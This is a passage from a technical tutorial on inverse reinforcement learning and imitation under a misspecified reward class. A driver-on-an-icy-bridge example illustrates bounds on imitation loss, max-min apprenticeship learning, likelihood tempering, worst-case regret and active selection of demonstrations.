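The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is the share of probability we would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the total reward of a trip always lies within a range of width R, moving that share changes the average reward by at most R times as much:

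value of driver − value of noisy policy ≤ R × total variation.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note that some reward reaches this limit exactly if each state includes the full history of the trip. We would have to know something about the reward to improve on this limit.

*Pinsker's inequality*, a standard result in information theory, bounds total variation by √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence. The loss is therefore at most R × √(KL/2).

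In the driver example, the true reward for each decision lies between 0 and 5. H1 has a visit-weighted KL of 0.0127, so the total variation is at most √0.00635, or about 0.08. The noisy policy can therefore lose at most 0.40 per decision compared with the driver. It actually loses 0.036, because crossings make up 1% of decisions and it slows down at 72 fewer of every hundred crossings, each worth 5.

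| | H1 | H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the loss, slowing down worth 5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Actual loss, slowing down worth 5 | 0.036 | 0.108 |
| Bound on the loss, slowing down worth 500 | 40 | 57 |
| Actual loss, slowing down worth 500 | 3.7 | 0.108 |

When slowing down is worth 5, the reward that fits better also gives the better noisy policy. Once slowing down is worth more than about 15, the reward that fits better gives the worse noisy policy. When slowing down is worth 500, the best and worst policies differ in value by only about 6 per decision, so a bound of 40 doesn't exclude any policy.

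The bound is loose because it allows for the whole misfit falling where it would do the most harm. If we know the KL divergence and the range of rewards in each state, we can apply Pinsker's inequality to each state separately and add up the results. For H1, this gives 0.01 × 5 × √(1.266/2), or about 0.040, which is close to the actual loss. When slowing down is worth 500, the bounds are 4.1 for H1 and 0.11 for H2, which is the correct order. But this calculation requires the range of rewards in each state, which the likelihood doesn't take into account.

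### Longer trips

Over a longer trip, a machine that makes different choices from the driver may end up in different places. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, explain why we can still use the driver's record to put an upper limit on the machine's loss. Suppose the driver and the machine both choose an action in every state, but only one of them controls the car. Until they first disagree, the car makes the same trip whoever is in control. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same in both cases, and the loss is at most R times that chance.

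This argument uses the KL divergence for the whole trip, which grows with the number of decisions. At 0.0127 nats per decision, Pinsker's bound on the total variation reaches 1 after about 158 decisions. The bound then does not rule out the machine losing the entire range of rewards.

Foster, Block and Misra prove that if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the loss is at most 4R times the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible trips. The squared distance is never larger than the KL divergence, so the loss is also at most 4R × KL. Dividing the KL divergence by 100 divides this bound by 100, but divides Pinsker's by only 10. This bound is tighter than Pinsker's whenever the KL divergence is below 1/32, or about 0.03 nats.

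For a demonstrator who chooses at random, the bound has another term that depends on how much the demonstrator's possible choices differ in value. This term shrinks only in proportion to the Hellinger distance, rather than its square. Neither bound assumes that the demonstrator performs well.

Foster and colleagues also trained networks to imitate expert programs in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, using episodes of different lengths. They rescaled the rewards so that the total had the same range at every length. The imitators did not fall further behind the experts in longer episodes. The main results apply only when the imitator's model can represent the expert, so they don't cover cases where every candidate reward is wrong.

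### What has to hold in deployment

These bounds are useful only if the smallest KL divergence on the list is small in absolute terms. The best-fitting hypothesis can still fit poorly, and at a divergence of 2 nats per decision, Pinsker's bound is the entire range of rewards. The log-likelihood doesn't directly show how small the divergence is, because it also includes the driver's own randomness. H1 has an average log-likelihood of −0.589 per decision and H2 has −0.603, but we can't tell that these are good unless we know that no model can do better than −0.577. We could estimate that figure for two kinds of situation, but it is much harder when the record contains thousands of states that the driver visited once each.

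High stakes also make the requirement very strict. To keep Pinsker's bound below 0.1 when rewards range over 500, the KL divergence must be below 0.00000008 nats per decision. A learner would need about 58 million decisions on average to favour the true reward by 100 to 1 over a hypothesis with that divergence.

The best-fitting model can also lead to a much worse policy than another model on the list. Suppose a trip has 1,000 decisions and its total reward lies between 0 and 1. Model A predicts the driver perfectly except on one trip in 10,000, where its prediction loss is 5 nats at every decision. Model B has a prediction loss of 0.0004 nats at every decision of every trip. The average loss per trip is 0.5 nats for A and 0.4 for B, so B fits better. But copying A reduces the average reward per trip by at most 0.0001, while copying B can reduce it by about 0.35 if B's small errors are independent.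 The learner rejects A because of a rare failure, whereas in the driver example it overlooks a rare failure.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the best-fitting model's squared Hellinger distance can exceed the smallest available by a factor that grows with sequence length. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this in general, although their construction uses a very slightly misspecified model. Another estimator avoids the problem but requires too much computation for large models.

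For the guarantee to hold, the machine must also follow the noisy policy. Suppose that under one hypothesis, holding speed on the bridge is worth 0.1 more than slowing down. The noisy policy for that hypothesis slows down on 47.5% of crossings, but the optimal policy never does. The optimal policy is better than the noisy one under the inferred reward, but it may be worse under the true reward. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound for the optimal policy, because the driver sometimes takes the side street and the optimal policy never does, which makes the KL divergence between them infinite.

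The environment has to stay the same too. If the car becomes a shuttle that only crosses the bridge, H1's noisy policy loses 3.6 per decision compared with the driver. The bound of 0.40 doesn't apply, because we calculated it for a record in which the bridge made up 1% of decisions.

Finally, the driver has to choose well, because the bounds compare the machine with the driver, not with the best policy. The driver already loses 0.267 per decision by sometimes choosing the worse action, so H1's noisy policy has a total regret of 0.303. A driver with the same preferences but a β of 0.1 would slow down on only 62% of crossings, and a machine that fitted this behaviour perfectly would hold speed on the other 38%.

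Optimising the inferred reward would remove the driver's random mistakes, but it would also give up the guarantee.

### Matching value instead of behaviour

Some methods are designed to match the value of the expert's policy directly. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just hit another one. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the expected discounted totals of each feature, so the policy's value is the same weighted sum of these totals. If the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1 and the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, the values of their policies differ by at most ε. This holds for every such set of weights, so the learner doesn't have to find the right one.

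The algorithm starts with any policy. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the largest margin, and adds the best policy for those weights to the collection. Once no weights give the expert a margin above ε, some random mixture of the policies matches the expert closely enough. The number of recorded trips needed doesn't depend on the number of states. With four features, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible 10, about 4,060 trips are enough for 95% confidence.

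Rare situations still require a tight tolerance. If the bridge makes up 1% of decisions, a machine that never slows down there matches the driver's overall rate of slowing down on ice to within 0.01 per decision. If slowing down earns a reward of 500, that mismatch lowers the average reward by about 5 per decision.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) pointed out a limit of this guarantee. An apprentice that matches the expert's features does almost as well as the expert, so it does badly if the expert does. The paper instead treats the problem as a game in which the apprentice chooses a policy and an opponent then chooses the reward under which the apprentice does worst compared with the expert. The apprentice looks for the policy with the best worst case, which is called a *max-min* objective.

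The apprentice can always do at least as well as the expert, whichever reward the opponent chooses. This is because some policy matches the expert for any fixed reward, and von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that it makes no difference in this game which player chooses first. The apprentice can do better than the expert if a single policy improves on the expert under every reward the opponent could choose. To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on the features and repeatedly find the best policy for the current weights. After each round, they shift weight towards the features on which that policy did worst compared with the expert. The final policy picks one of these policies at random at the start of each trip.

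In the driver example, we can treat H1 and H2 as the two features, so the opponent can choose either reward or any mixture of them. The table shows how much each policy gains over the driver per decision when the bridge makes up 1% of decisions.

| Policy | Gain under H1 | Gain under H2 | Worst case | Gain under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, slow down on ice | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
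| Main road, hold speed on ice | 0.276 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.217 |

The apprentice therefore takes the main road and slows down, which is the best policy under the true reward. This result also depends much less on the driver's route than the choice by likelihood does. The max-min policy slows down on at least 99.3% of crossings whatever share of decisions the bridge makes up, while the choice by likelihood changes from H1 to H2 when that share passes 2.04%.

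The true reward is on neither player's list, but it equals about 0.45 times H1 plus 1.09 times H2. Any policy that beats the driver under both H1 and H2 therefore beats the driver under the true reward. The same guarantee holds for every reward that makes the main road worth 1 and slowing down worth up to 10. If slowing down is worth 500, the guarantee no longer applies, although the policy happens to still be the best one. If holding speed scored higher under both rewards on the list, the max-min policy would hold speed too.

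When the true reward is outside the class, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of up to 0.01 in each state's reward adds 2 to the possible loss in Syed and Schapire's bound, on a scale where total values range from −100 to 100.

### When likelihood also matches value

Likelihood and the max-min objective are more closely related than the driver example suggests. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies a version of the game that gives the machine a bonus of τ times its policy's entropy, a measure of randomness. The best policy for any reward is therefore a noisy one. The paper first considers a learner that chooses the reward before the machine chooses a policy, and picks the reward under which the best noisy policy beats the demonstrator by the least. With unlimited data, this is exactly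 the reward that maximises the likelihood.

When τ = 1, a learner that chooses the reward first therefore picks H1 if its only options are H1 and H2. The order stops mattering if the learner can also choose any mixture of the two. The best-fitting mixture is about 68% H1 and 32% H2, with a visit-weighted KL of 0.0056, less than half of H1's. Under this mixture, slowing down is worth 0.95 more than holding speed, so even a machine that optimises it slows down. But if the bridge made up less than about 0.28% of decisions, holding speed would be worth more under the best-fitting mixture.

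When the class of rewards contains all such mixtures, the max-min policy's loss compared with the demonstrator is at most

τ × (largest possible difference in entropy) + 2 × (sampling error).

The sampling error is the largest error, over all rewards in the class, that comes from estimating the demonstrator's value from a finite record. The bound holds for every reward in the class at once, so it applies to the true reward only if that reward is in the class. The demonstrator doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann formula.

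This can succeed where Pinsker's bound fails. For example, suppose slowing down is worth 500 and the driver is distracted on one crossing in ten. The learner knows that slowing down matters 500 times as much as taking the main road, and has to infer only the scale, a number c between 0 and 1. The true reward has c = 1, but under that reward the Boltzmann formula gives almost no chance of holding speed on ice, so the best fit is c of about 0.0057.

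| | Takes the main road | Slows down on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 73.1% | 90.0% |
| Noisy policy of the best-fitting reward | 50.1% | 94.5% |

The visit-weighted KL is 0.109, which gives a useless Pinsker bound of 117 per decision. But the noisy policy does exactly as well as the driver under the true reward, because it loses 0.227 per decision at junctions and gains 0.227 on the bridge. These amounts cancel because the learner chooses c to maximise the average log-likelihood. The derivative of that log-likelihood with respect to c is the driver's average true reward minus the model's, and it is zero at the best fit, so the two averages are equal. With unlimited data, the max-min theorem's bound is 0.69 per decision, since the entropy of a choice between two actions can vary by at most ln 2, and this bound would be the same if slowing down were worth 5,000.

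This protection disappears if the learner is wrong about the ratio of 500. Suppose slowing down is worth only 5 times as much as taking the main road. The same noisy policy then gets 0.225 less reward per decision than the driver, because its extra caution on the bridge no longer makes up for its choices at junctions.

Ziebart and colleagues say their likelihood-based method has the same performance guarantees as earlier methods. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how quickly the fit improves with data. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, the KL divergence approaches the order of the best-fitting reward's divergence, plus an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded trips. The sampling error in the max-min bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound has no term for how badly the model fits the demonstrator's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen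 and Kamgarpour's paper is purely theoretical, and they leave it to later work to test how the results carry over to practical problems.

### When the machine cannot copy the expert

So far, we have assumed that the machine can carry out any policy, including the driver's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies machines that can't do everything the expert does. For example, a humanoid robot may be unable to jump as high as a person, and a self-driving car may not recognise a hand signal at a junction. The paper assumes that the true reward is in the learner's class but that the expert's policy may be outside the set of policies the machine can carry out. In that case, the machine has to make some mistakes, and the max-min objective favours those that lose the least reward under the worst reward function in the class.

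Their first algorithm, STILE, compares every pair of available policies. With enough data, its loss is at most proportional to the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest behaviour any available policy can produce. STILE is impractical for neural networks because there are far too many pairs to compare. They also cite a proof that no algorithm can be efficient in every such problem. Even with access to queries about how good each action is for the expert, a learner may need twice as many queries for every extra step, so 30 steps could require about a billion.

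A second algorithm, GUITAR, reduces the search by letting the machine start its practice from useful states instead of finding its way there from the beginning. With unlimited expert data, its loss over H steps is at most

H × (completeness error) + H² × (search error) + H × √(ln(number of rewards)/n),

where n is now the number of training rounds. The completeness error is the extra improvement the machine could make in the expert's states if it could take any action there, in the worst case over policies and rewards. Longer practice reduces the last two terms but not the first. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues emphasise that the first term grows only in proportion to H. But each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than H. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the completeness error is well below 1, and it can be as large as H.

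The researchers tested GUITAR on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route. Practising from the expert's states didn't help, because the robot couldn't reach many of them. GUITAR instead had the robot practise from states on the best route it could take. Of the methods that involve practice in the environment, only GUITAR solved the maze. In a milder version, the robot ran out of time before reaching the second half of the expert's route, and GUITAR learned faster than the method that used the expert's states. It also learned faster than a standard method when the researchers changed the lengths of simulated robots' limbs and the ranges of their joints.

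These tests gave GUITAR a considerable advantage because its practice states came from the best policy the robot could carry out, which a designer would not normally have. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues separately tested data from worse policies. They also acknowledge that their completeness error doesn't capture whether a machine can recover from a mistake, and give the example of a cliff, where no policy can recover after one slip.

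## What can a learner do instead of trusting the best fit?

H1 fits the driver's record better than H2 because the likelihood counts every decision equally, and 99% of the decisions happen at junctions. To avoid relying on H1 just because it fits better, a learner can change how it scores the hypotheses, how much it trusts the scores, which situations it observes or which hypotheses it considers. Each change can make the car slow down on the icy bridge, but each has a drawback.

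### Checking the fit in each situation

A learner who checks the icy bridge separately can see that H1 is wrong there, even though H1 fits better overall. A record of 1,000 decisions contains about ten crossings of the bridge, and the driver will most likely slow down on all ten. Under H1, the probability of this is 0.269¹⁰, or about 2 in a million. Even five crossings would be enough to cast doubt on H1, because under H1 the probability that the driver slows down on all five is about 1 in 700.

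But the same test rejects H2 even more firmly. In 990 junction decisions, the driver takes the main road about 724 times, while H2 predicts about 616. If H2 were true, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a billion records. With so many decisions, the test detects even a small error, so ranking the hypotheses by statistical significance would put H1 first again.

Comparing the size of each error is more useful. H1 loses 1.27 nats per decision in its worst situation, the bridge, and H2 loses 0.026 in its worst, the junctions. A learner that picks the hypothesis with the smallest worst-situation loss chooses H2, however rarely the driver crosses the bridge. Only H2 ranks the driver's usual action first in both situations.

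Judging a reward by its worst situation works only if the learner has several decisions from each situation. Suppose the record contains 1,000 different icy bridges, each crossed once. The driver holds speed on about seven of them, and on each of those the true reward loses 5.0 nats, because it gives holding speed a probability of only 0.0067. H1 loses at most 1.31 nats on any bridge, so it looks better than the true reward by this measure. The learner could group all the icy bridges together, but someone would have to know in advance that ice matters. A designer who groups roads by type alone would mix the icy bridges with the dry ones.

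This kind of check also can't distinguish a skid penalty of 5 from one of 500, because the driver slows down almost every time under either penalty. If the driver never crosses the bridge in winter, there is no winter behaviour to check.

### Giving important predictions more weight

Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions that seem closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right. The extra weight these predictions need can be small. In their example of the 99 dull days, with the probabilities we used earlier, the hypothesis with the right goal overtakes "enjoys dull work" once day 100 counts about 2.1 times as much as any other day. In the driver example, H2 overtakes H1 once each bridge decision counts about 2.06 times as much as a junction decision.

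We might base the weights on the stakes, meaning the difference in value between the two actions. But that difference depends on the reward the learner is trying to infer.

| Source of the stakes | Weight of a junction decision | Weight of a bridge decision | Weighted loss of H1 | Weighted loss of H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0127 | 0.0261 |
| H2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.0633 | 0.0130 |
| True reward | 1 | 5 | 0.0633 | 0.0261 |

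H1 and H2 each fit best when the weights come from their own stakes, so a learner that alternates between inferring the reward and recalculating the weights will stay with whichever hypothesis it starts from. Weighting each decision by its largest stakes under any hypothesis would favour H2 here, but a single far-fetched hypothesis in which the choice of road matters enormously would reverse the result. The weights have to come from somewhere else, such as accident statistics. They don't need to be exact when the bridge makes up 1% of decisions, because any ratio above 2.06 is enough. If the bridge made up 0.1%, the ratio would have to exceed about 21, and the true stakes of 5 to 1 would not be enough.

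A related method, *loss-calibrated inference*, assumes the stakes are known. *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani, 2011) starts from the usual two steps of Bayesian decision-making, which are to work out how probable each possibility is and then choose the action with the smallest expected loss. The exact probabilities are often too hard to compute, so people replace them with a simpler distribution, usually one with a small KL divergence from the exact one. This can lead to a bad decision even when the approximation looks good.

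Their example is a nuclear power plant whose temperature is uncertain. Shutting it down has a moderate cost, but leaving it on above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The exact probability distribution over temperature has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one near the critical point. One standard approximation fits a bell curve to the large peak and ignores the small one. Another matches the overall mean and variance but still gives too low a probability of overheating, so the operator leaves the plant on. A loss-calibrated approximation may resemble the exact distribution less closely, but it leads to the same decision as the exact distribution, which is to shut the plant down.

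The method chooses the approximation whose recommended action has the smallest expected loss under the exact distribution. If the task is to report a distribution and the loss is logarithmic, this criterion reduces to KL divergence, so KL divergence is already the right measure for someone who only needs to predict the driver. On a test classification problem, the method did better than a standard approximation, and its advantage was clearest when one kind of error carried a larger loss than the other.

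Loss calibration doesn't help with the driver example, because with two hypotheses the learner can compute the probabilities exactly, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues point out that exact probabilities are already optimal by their criterion. The problem is the hypotheses. Slowing down gains 5 if H2 is right and loses 1 if H1 is right, so a machine that maximises expected value slows down only while H2's probability is above one sixth. After 1,000 decisions, that probability is about 1 in 670,000, so the machine doesn't slow down.

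*Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes* (2019) describes loss calibration as reweighting the likelihood by a loss that depends on the hypothesis. For the driver, this multiplies H2's odds by 5 only once, and H1's lead cancels that after about 120 decisions. Steinhardt and Evans's suggestion is stronger because it applies the extra weight to every new crossing, so the effect grows as more crossings are observed. The 2019 paper proves that loss-calibrated decisions approach the best ones for the true parameter as data accumulate, but this doesn't help when the true reward isn't among the hypotheses.

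### Updating more slowly

A learner can also keep the scores but give them less weight. *Generalised Bayesian updating* raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. With η = 1 this is ordinary updating, and with η = 0 the data don't change the learner's beliefs. After 1,000 decisions, H1's average lead of 13.4 nats becomes 13.4η. The machine slows down as long as the odds in favour of H1 are below 5 to 1, which requires 13.4η < ln 5, or η below about 0.12. After 10,000 decisions the limit falls to about 0.012, so any fixed learning rate above 0 only postpones the mistake.

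*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses the learning rate to solve a different problem, in which ordinary updating doesn't find the best fit. Half of the data points lie exactly at the origin, and the other half scatter around a flat line. The model wrongly assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line is the best available hypothesis, but with 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, ordinary updating favours wiggly curves that follow the noise.

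The SafeBayes method chooses the learning rate from the data. For each candidate rate, it goes through the observations in order and predicts each one using a hypothesis drawn at random from the current probabilities. It then keeps the rate with the smallest expected total log loss. In the polynomial example, this gave a rate of about 0.4 and much better predictions.

SafeBayes aims for the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence, which for the driver is H1. Randomly drawn hypotheses predict the driver best when nearly all of them are H1, so SafeBayes would tend to choose the highest learning rate it allows. Grünwald and van Ommen say that the hypothesis closest in KL divergence is often of no interest in its own right. They want it because in linear regression it also gives the smallest squared error, but KL divergence has no such link to choosing the right action on ice.

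Slowing the learning moderately isn't enough. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) prove for a broad class of models that the probabilities still concentrate around the best fit if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Predictive accuracy also gives little guidance on which fixed rate to use, since *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) reports that the choice has no meaningful effect on predictions once the sample is reasonably large.

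However, Bayesian cross-validation, one of the methods Ray and colleagues tested, does reduce the rate quickly enough. In simulated regressions with an important variable missing, it chose rates that fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, while SafeBayes settled on a roughly constant rate. Bayesian cross-validation leaves out each observation in turn and scores the average prediction of all the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. This average can predict better than any single hypothesis. For the driver, the best average gives H2 a weight of about 27%, because a little of H2 greatly improves the predictions on the bridge. The machine would slow down, since that weight is above one sixth. But if the bridge made up only 0.1% of decisions, H2's weight would be about 4%, and the machine would hold speed.

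Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, offer a reason for limiting how much the learner can ever conclude. If the model is only roughly right, we shouldn't ask how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. We should ask how probable it is that the hypothesis would produce data close to them. This is approximately the same as replacing n observations with an effective number,

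1/(1/n + 1/α),

which never exceeds α. The value of α is one divided by the expected size of the misfit, measured as a KL divergence.

In their example, scientists test whether an outcome has a probability of exactly one half, but recording errors shift the observed rate to 51%, so ordinary updating eventually rejects the correct hypothesis. Updating with a tolerance of about two percentage points (α = 1,250) keeps the hypothesis probable no matter how much data they collect. If the observed rate is 56%, both methods reject the hypothesis.

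In the driver example, someone who expects a misfit of 0.0127 nats, the size of H1's, would choose an α of about 79. H1's lead then never exceeds 1.06 nats, so H2 keeps a probability of at least 26% on average and the machine still slows down. The drawback is that the learner stays uncertain even when it needn't be. If the true reward were on the list, its odds over H1 would also level off at about 2.7 to 1. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is that the result can be less certain than one would like if the model turns out to be better than expected.

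### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The learner can keep every hypothesis that fits nearly as well as the best one and choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, without assigning probabilities to H1 and H2. Suppose the machine slows down on the bridge with probability q. Its regret per crossing is q if H1 is right and 5(1 − q) if H2 is right. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives q = 5/6 and a worst-case regret of about 0.83. The worst-case regret is 1 for always slowing down and 5 for always holding speed.

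The machine still crosses at full speed one time in six, and under the true reward it loses 0.83 per crossing, compared with 0.03 for the driver. If it had to choose a single action for every crossing, it would always slow down and lose nothing. Randomizing would limit its loss if H1 were true, but H1 is false. The earlier max-min methods compare each policy with the demonstrator, whereas this method compares it with the best policy under each hypothesis.

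Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, develop the idea for rewards that fit equally well. Their *feasible set* contains every reward consistent with the evidence, which can include demonstrations and comparisons. They specify what the reward will be used for, such as planning in a new environment, and a loss for each possible answer under each reward. The learner picks the answer whose largest loss over the set is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the set and treat it as the true one.

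They call the remaining worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that purpose. Suppose the only candidates are the true reward and H1, and the car records the driver only in summer, so both fit equally well. The uninformativeness is then zero for driving in summer and 0.83 per crossing for driving on ice, which shows the designer that the summer record isn't enough for winter. If the driver adds that slowing down on ice is better than holding speed, this removes H1 from the feasible set, and the uninformativeness for driving on ice falls to zero.

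Lazzati and Metelli also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower task of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in value that any feasible reward allows, and returns the midpoint. In their small demonstration, a simulated person called Alice valued three kinds of object on a three-lane road, and the learner had six pieces of evidence about her preferences. The true difference between always steering right and always steering left was 0.39. The feasible differences ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned 0.20 with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward would have guaranteed only an error of at most 1.64. But because the range includes zero, the learner still couldn't tell which policy Alice preferred.

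Rewards that tie and rewards that fit almost equally well need different treatment. Neither H1 nor H2 reproduces the driver's behaviour exactly, so the feasible set is empty if exact agreement is required. Lazzati and Metelli's framework allows some slack, for example by accepting every reward under which the demonstrator loses at most t compared with the best policy. The driver loses 0.276 per decision under H1, 0.267 under the true reward and 0.133 under H2. Setting t to 0.2 would therefore keep H2 but exclude both H1 and the true reward.

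If we set the slack in terms of likelihood instead, it has to grow with the number of recorded decisions to keep H2. A standard 95% confidence region for one unknown number keeps everything within 1.92 nats of the best fit, which excludes H2 after about 143 decisions. A slack of 0.02 nats per decision keeps H2 permanently, but it may also keep much else. Suppose the learner allows the value of slowing down minus the value of holding speed to be any number. At junctions it fits the driver exactly, and on the bridge the slack allows differences from −1.9 to about 305. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret then slows down on 99.4% of crossings, which is sensible, but its worst-case regret is 1.9 per crossing.

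The worst-case limit on the machine's loss is also guaranteed only if the true reward is in the feasible set. The limit calculated from H1 and H2 is 0.83 per crossing, but if slowing down were really worth 500, a machine that slowed down five times in six would lose about 83 per crossing, a hundred times the limit.

### Choosing where to watch the demonstrator

If the record contains too few bridges, the learner can ask for more. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for choosing which environments to ask about. The learner first calculates how much a slight change in the reward would change the expert's behaviour in each environment. The larger the change, the more informative the environment. The learner then requests a demonstration in the environment where the ratio of this new information to what it has already collected about the same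 aspects of the reward is largest.

For a simplified driver, the value of slowing down and the value of the main road are two separate unknowns. The information gained from one more crossing or junction decision is then proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of that kind already collected. With 990 junction decisions and ten crossings, 1/n is about 0.001 for junction decisions and 0.1 for crossings, so the learner asks for crossings until it has equal numbers of both. On an evenly split record, H1 loses 0.63 nats per decision and H2 loses 0.013.

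The paper proves that, after a first phase of trying every environment, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, not on the number of environments. An environment outside the available set may have an additional loss that more demonstrations don't reduce, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

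In a variant of the earlier experiment on random environments, the ten environments differed from each other to varying degrees. The table shows the worst loss in new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| How the learner chose environments | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| By information from the start | 0.126 |
| Each in turn, then by information | 0.136 |
| An earlier method that designs environments | 0.165 |
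| Each in turn throughout | 0.196 |
| One environment throughout | 0.244 |

The first phase, which the proof requires, made the results slightly worse. In another experiment with 100 small mazes, a learner that chose mazes from the start by how informative their demonstrations were likely to be did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The method often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the reachable squares were worth the same.

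These experiments used small environments and simulated experts who behaved exactly as the learner assumed. For the imperfect experts we discussed earlier, whose behaviour a single nearby reward explains, the guarantee includes an extra loss proportional to the expert's own loss. More demonstrations don't remove it. The nearby reward also has to be in the learner's class, so the result doesn't cover a learner that considers only H1 and H2. Nor does it cover a driver whose mistakes depend on the conditions, such as one who overlooks ice only at night.

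Asking people to drive on ice is dangerous, so the crossings would probably take place in a simulator, where drivers may be less careful. And some questions about what people want can't be answered in any environment. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The hypothesis that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations, but it may still be false. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not infer someone's true values even from an endless series of random scenarios. One proposal they mention is to rely on choices people make after careful reflection, but they say this is still hard to turn into a workable algorithm.

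### Adding hypotheses

The most direct remedy is to add a better reward to the list. Checking each situation suggests one, since H1 is right at junctions and H2 is right on the bridge. A reward that combines them is the true reward, and after 1,000 decisions it leads H1 by an average of 12.7 nats, or odds of about 320,000 to 1. The share of bridge decisions then no longer affects which hypothesis eventually fits best.

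In a real problem, the designer can't be sure of finding the missing reward this way, so they might let the learner choose any value for each situation, though this takes more data. If the driver slows down on all ten crossings, the likelihood keeps rising as the value of slowing down increases, so there is no finite best estimate. At the usual 95% level, the record rules out only values below about 1.05. The learner has the right action, but it can't tell how long a detour the driver would accept to avoid the bridge.

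A larger class can also fit accidental features of the data as if they were meaningful. Miller and Dunson simulate data from two groups, each with a slightly lopsided distribution, and fit a model that assumes symmetrical groups but allows any number of them. As the data grow, the model adds more and more small groups to reproduce the lopsided shapes, which makes the two real groups hard to see. Similarly, a reward learner with a flexible class could explain a driver's habits with a long list of preferences that the driver doesn't have.

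Richer models of how people choose create another problem, because several explanations may fit the behaviour exactly. Suppose a driver slows down on 90% of icy crossings. If the learner assumes that the driver always sees the ice, the Boltzmann formula gives a single answer, that slowing down is worth 2.2 more than holding speed. Now suppose the learner allows for drivers who sometimes miss the ice and always hold speed when they do.

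| Chance of seeing the ice | Value of slowing down minus holding speed | Probability of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 90.6% | 5 | 90% |
| 90% | 500 | 90% |

All three explanations fit perfectly, as do all the combinations in between, so observing more crossings of the same kind can't separate them. The narrower class gave one answer, but it was right only if the driver never missed the ice. If the learner also lets β be negative, to allow for people who systematically choose what is worse for them, reversing every preference fits just as well.

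Adding hypotheses therefore replaces a wrong answer with several possible ones. AuxDPO, the method for training language models on comparisons, largely avoids this problem because the numbers it adds don't affect the best small change to the policy. A learner that needs to know what the driver wants has to narrow the possibilities another way. Assumptions about psychology can help, as when allowing for procrastination in the model led to the correct interpretation of Alice's delay. But behaviour alone can't confirm such assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks. Whether this reveals anything about the pilot's values depends on mental processes that the learner never observes.

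When the explanations predict different behaviour in some situation, the learner can observe what people do there. If a sign warns every driver of the ice before the bridge, a driver for whom slowing down is worth 2.2 will slow down on 90% of crossings, but one for whom it is worth 5 will slow down on 99.3%. Until it has seen those crossings, a learner that plans for the worst case can act as if skidding on the ice might have a reward of −500.
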